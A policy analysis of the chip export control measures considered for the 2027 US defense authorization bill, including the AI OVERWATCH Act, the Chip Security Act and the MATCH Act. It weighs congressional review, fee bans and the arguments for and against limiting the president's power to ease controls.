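The House has passed its version of the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. In November House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3 Scott backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one congressional leaders needed to include them in the defense bill.

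Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4. Earlier versions and press reports show roughly what it will contain.

The U.S. Senate's ***AI OVERWATCH Act*** (2026) is the most important of the three for chip sales. Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on April 30. It divides data center chips into two groups.

BIS would have to refuse every license to sell "restricted" chips to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or owned by a parent based there. A chip is restricted if its total processing performance is 21,000 or more. That threshold covers Nvidia's main Blackwell chips but not its H200 (about 15,800) or AMD's MI325X (about 20,900).

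The April text applied a much lower limit of 4,800 to chips that companies first marketed after January 1, 2026. Nvidia has twice designed chips for China that fell just below a threshold, and this limit would make that harder. It would ban even some new chips less than a third as powerful as the H200, and would probably ban the weaker Blackwell that Trump floated in 2025.

For "covered" chips, a wider group that includes the H200 and H20, BIS would have to send the proposed license to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. For proposals sent between July 10 and September 7, when Congress usually takes a long recess, the wait would be 60 days. BIS would also have to certify, with supporting analysis, that:

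- the buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance work and will not do so;
- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans;
- the sale will not reduce the US lead in computing power;
- the sale will not harm national security.

The first certification would have been hard to make for the 272,000 chips that BIS approved for companies on the Pentagon's list. The second reflects the concern of FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, that American companies should not have to wait in line behind customers in rival countries.

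The April text contains no presidential waiver. It excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers, and it lets American companies with good security send chips to most other countries without a license. To qualify, a company would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States, pass annual audits, and have no more than 10 percent ownership from rival countries.

The April text would also cancel all existing licenses for covered chips. Nvidia appears to have delivered fewer than 90,000 of the 580,000 H200s that BIS had approved by May, so the cancellation could end its permission to sell about 490,000 more.

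The bill has since weakened in some ways. The April text had no end date for the ban, though it let BIS redefine restricted chips after 24 months. By July the sponsors had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website. His *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes narrower certifications that cover American supply, existing rules on buyers, and remote access by unauthorized users. It does not mention canceling licenses.

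The December version also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, according to Faisal. If that provision becomes law, a president could no longer fully trade away BIS's November rule on remote access without Congress.

**The Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips after they are shipped abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version offered by Representative Bill Huizenga, starts with an assessment of possible methods, in consultation with the public and the State, Defense and Energy departments. Tracking could help officials check buyers' promises, which they now mostly take on trust, but it could not show how a buyer uses a chip that stays where it should be.

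**The MATCH Act** would restrict sales to China of chipmaking machines, including those made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner governments would have 150 days to align their export controls. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so companies would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

The bills may not become law, even with leaders' support. In 2025 the Senate passed Banks' GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but the final defense bill left it out, MeriTalk reported. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing. Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) reports that the companies lobbied the administration again this time. But Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*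 (2026) suggests that Trump may have to bargain with Congress.

Trump could veto the whole defense bill. He did so in December 2020, over other issues, and Congress overrode him.

### What a 30-day review can do

Mast introduced the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump approved H200 sales. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill's oversight to Congress's review of arms sales. For major arms sales, the president notifies Congress, which then has a set time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. Faisal reports that the December version of the chip bill would give Congress 30 days to block a license. The April Senate text required a 30-day wait but included no procedure for a vote.

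The arms sale procedure has a serious weakness because the president can veto a resolution blocking a sale. Opponents then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

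A similar review already applies to some sanctions on Russia. In January 2019, the Treasury planned to lift sanctions on companies linked to the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. Fifty-seven senators voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions, but it needed 60 votes to move forward, and the Treasury lifted them.

A review can have an effect even without a successful vote. The administration would have to name the buyer and defend the sale while Congress could still object, whereas now a chairman may publish the details months later. Presidents sometimes delay or change arms sales when senior lawmakers complain.

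Congress could make the review much stronger by requiring its approval before BIS eased certain controls. Either chamber could then block a sale by not approving it. But Congress would have to vote on individual licenses, or at least on each class of chip, and a sensible change could wait months for a floor vote.

### Would the bills stop another exchange?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop the government from trading permission to sell the most powerful chips by banning those sales for 18 months. If Trump signed it in late December 2026 and the ban began then, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before his term does. The government could still trade permission to sell less powerful chips, as long as BIS made the required certifications and Congress did not block the license.

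The April text requires BIS to report "any and all license conditions", which would reveal a payment written into a license. But officials denied that the 15 percent charge was a license condition, and the 25 percent charge is a tariff, so such a report could have left out both charges.

The bill also covers only chips, so its published terms would not stop a president from removing a company from the Entity List in return for farm purchases, or suspending the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths. A stronger ban on fees would leave different gaps.

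| Exchange | AI OVERWATCH Act | A stronger ban on fees |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE ban lifted, 2018 | Not covered | Not covered, because ZTE paid a penalty for breaking the law |
| Affiliates Rule suspended, 2025 | Not covered | Not covered, because no company paid |
| H20 sales, for magnets and 15 percent | 30-day review | Stops the payment but not the swap for magnets |
| H200 sales, for 25 percent | 30-day review | Stops the payment if the ban covers tariffs |
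| UAE chips and investment | Not covered | Covered only if the ban includes investment promises |
| Weaker Blackwell for China, floated in 2025 | Probably banned for 18 months | Stops any payment but not the sale |

### Other designs

ECRA already bans license fees, but the ban's scope is uncertain, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way around it. Export Compliance Daily reported that Thea Kendler, the former head of export licensing, raised the related problem of "side deals outside the licensing process".

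A clearer ban would cover any payment, tariff, shares or investment that officials request in connection with an export license, whatever other law they cite. It would have to exempt penalties for violations and the cost of genuine security measures, such as laboratory tests. Separately, Congress could let companies reclaim the tariff on chips that enter the country only for required testing, which would reduce the tariff's revenue to almost nothing.

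A fee ban does not stop governments from trading controls for other concessions. To address that, Congress could require BIS to publish a security finding before easing any control, explaining why it imposed the control, what has changed, and how the remaining risk compares with any benefit. Under that rule, BIS would have had to explain in July 2025 why the H20 was no longer at risk of ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, or admit that the risk remained and argue that getting magnets in return justified it.

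Officials could meet this requirement with empty phrases. The BIS press release on the H200, for example, repeats Trump's claim that the sales would "strengthen national security". The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act guards against this by requiring the underlying analysis and a separate assessment if the director of national intelligence disagrees. But only the committees would see these documents.

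A fee ban or a required finding would have little effect if nobody could enforce it. Congress could let competitors and American chip buyers sue over a payment or a missing finding, and have courts suspend the license until the government complied. The Constitution would still require plaintiffs to show a concrete harm. Limiting the suits to these two questions would keep judges from deciding how dangerous a chip is. The YMTC case suggests that courts can question the government's reasons for secrecy without publishing the secrets. But that case took two years, and most chips in a deal would have shipped by then.

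International commitments would bind a president more tightly. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom, in which one member could block another's request to sell certain restricted goods to the Soviet bloc. A similar agreement on AI chips could require Washington to get Dutch and Japanese consent before easing its own rules. This would address those governments' fear of bearing the costs of a policy that Washington later trades away. Under the MATCH Act, they would be expected to do more, but none of its reported terms commits Washington to keeping its own controls in return.

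But allies with a veto might also use it for commercial reasons, and Washington would have to accept limits on its own companies' sales. CoCom ended in 1994, and its successor gives members no veto.

### Objections to limiting the president

The best argument for leaving the president free to trade controls is that some are worth trading. In October 2025 China threatened rare earth supplies to factories around the world, and the two governments settled within three weeks. If Trump had needed a month's review before he could suspend the Affiliates Rule, China might have delayed its own concessions too. A required finding would have been less of an obstacle, because BIS could have written one in days and a severe magnet shortage would have been a good reason for the suspension.

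Making controls harder to ease could also make some of them less useful. For instance, a company on the Entity List would have less incentive to reform if its removal required a vote in Congress. Stricter procedures therefore make more sense for advanced chips, which Washington wants to keep from China however China behaves, than for companies that can earn removal by reforming.

A firm ban can also help a negotiator. If Congress has banned sales of Blackwell chips, Trump can tell Xi that he has no power to offer them, and China has less reason to withhold magnets in the hope of getting the chips. A statute would have settled the matter before Trump met Xi in September 2026. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on AI export controls while the two met, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

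China denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reports. If the bills pass in December, the truce will have only a few weeks left, and Trump could not offer to repeal them without Congress.

The chip industry's case is mainly about competition. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for leaving the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. Huang said in July 2025 that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", according to Export Compliance Daily. On this view, the bills would keep American companies out of China while Huawei improves. Huawei plans to release a new chip in early 2027, and under the April text's limits Nvidia could compete with it in China only with the aging H200 or a much weaker chip.

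The bills would cost Nvidia little at first, since it is not allowed to sell Blackwell chips to China now and has stopped shipping H200s. The industry's stronger point is that a fixed threshold could stay in force after it stops serving its purpose. An 18-month limit partly addresses that, but it also gives China and Nvidia a date to wait for. Nvidia's public position has shifted. At the December 3 hearing, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to fight his earlier bill and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?"

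ASML may have more to lose, because it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. American companies could also lose sales if their chips are tracked, since Beijing cited tracking proposals when it questioned the security of the H20. Nvidia nonetheless said in late November that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use software that can track its processors for US government audits.

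BIS may also lack the staff to do what the bills require. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that specialists had left and tens of thousands of license applications were stuck. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," one former official said. An understaffed bureau could delay harmless exports or sign certifications it had not properly checked. Congress would have to fund more engineers and analysts as well as require more analysis.
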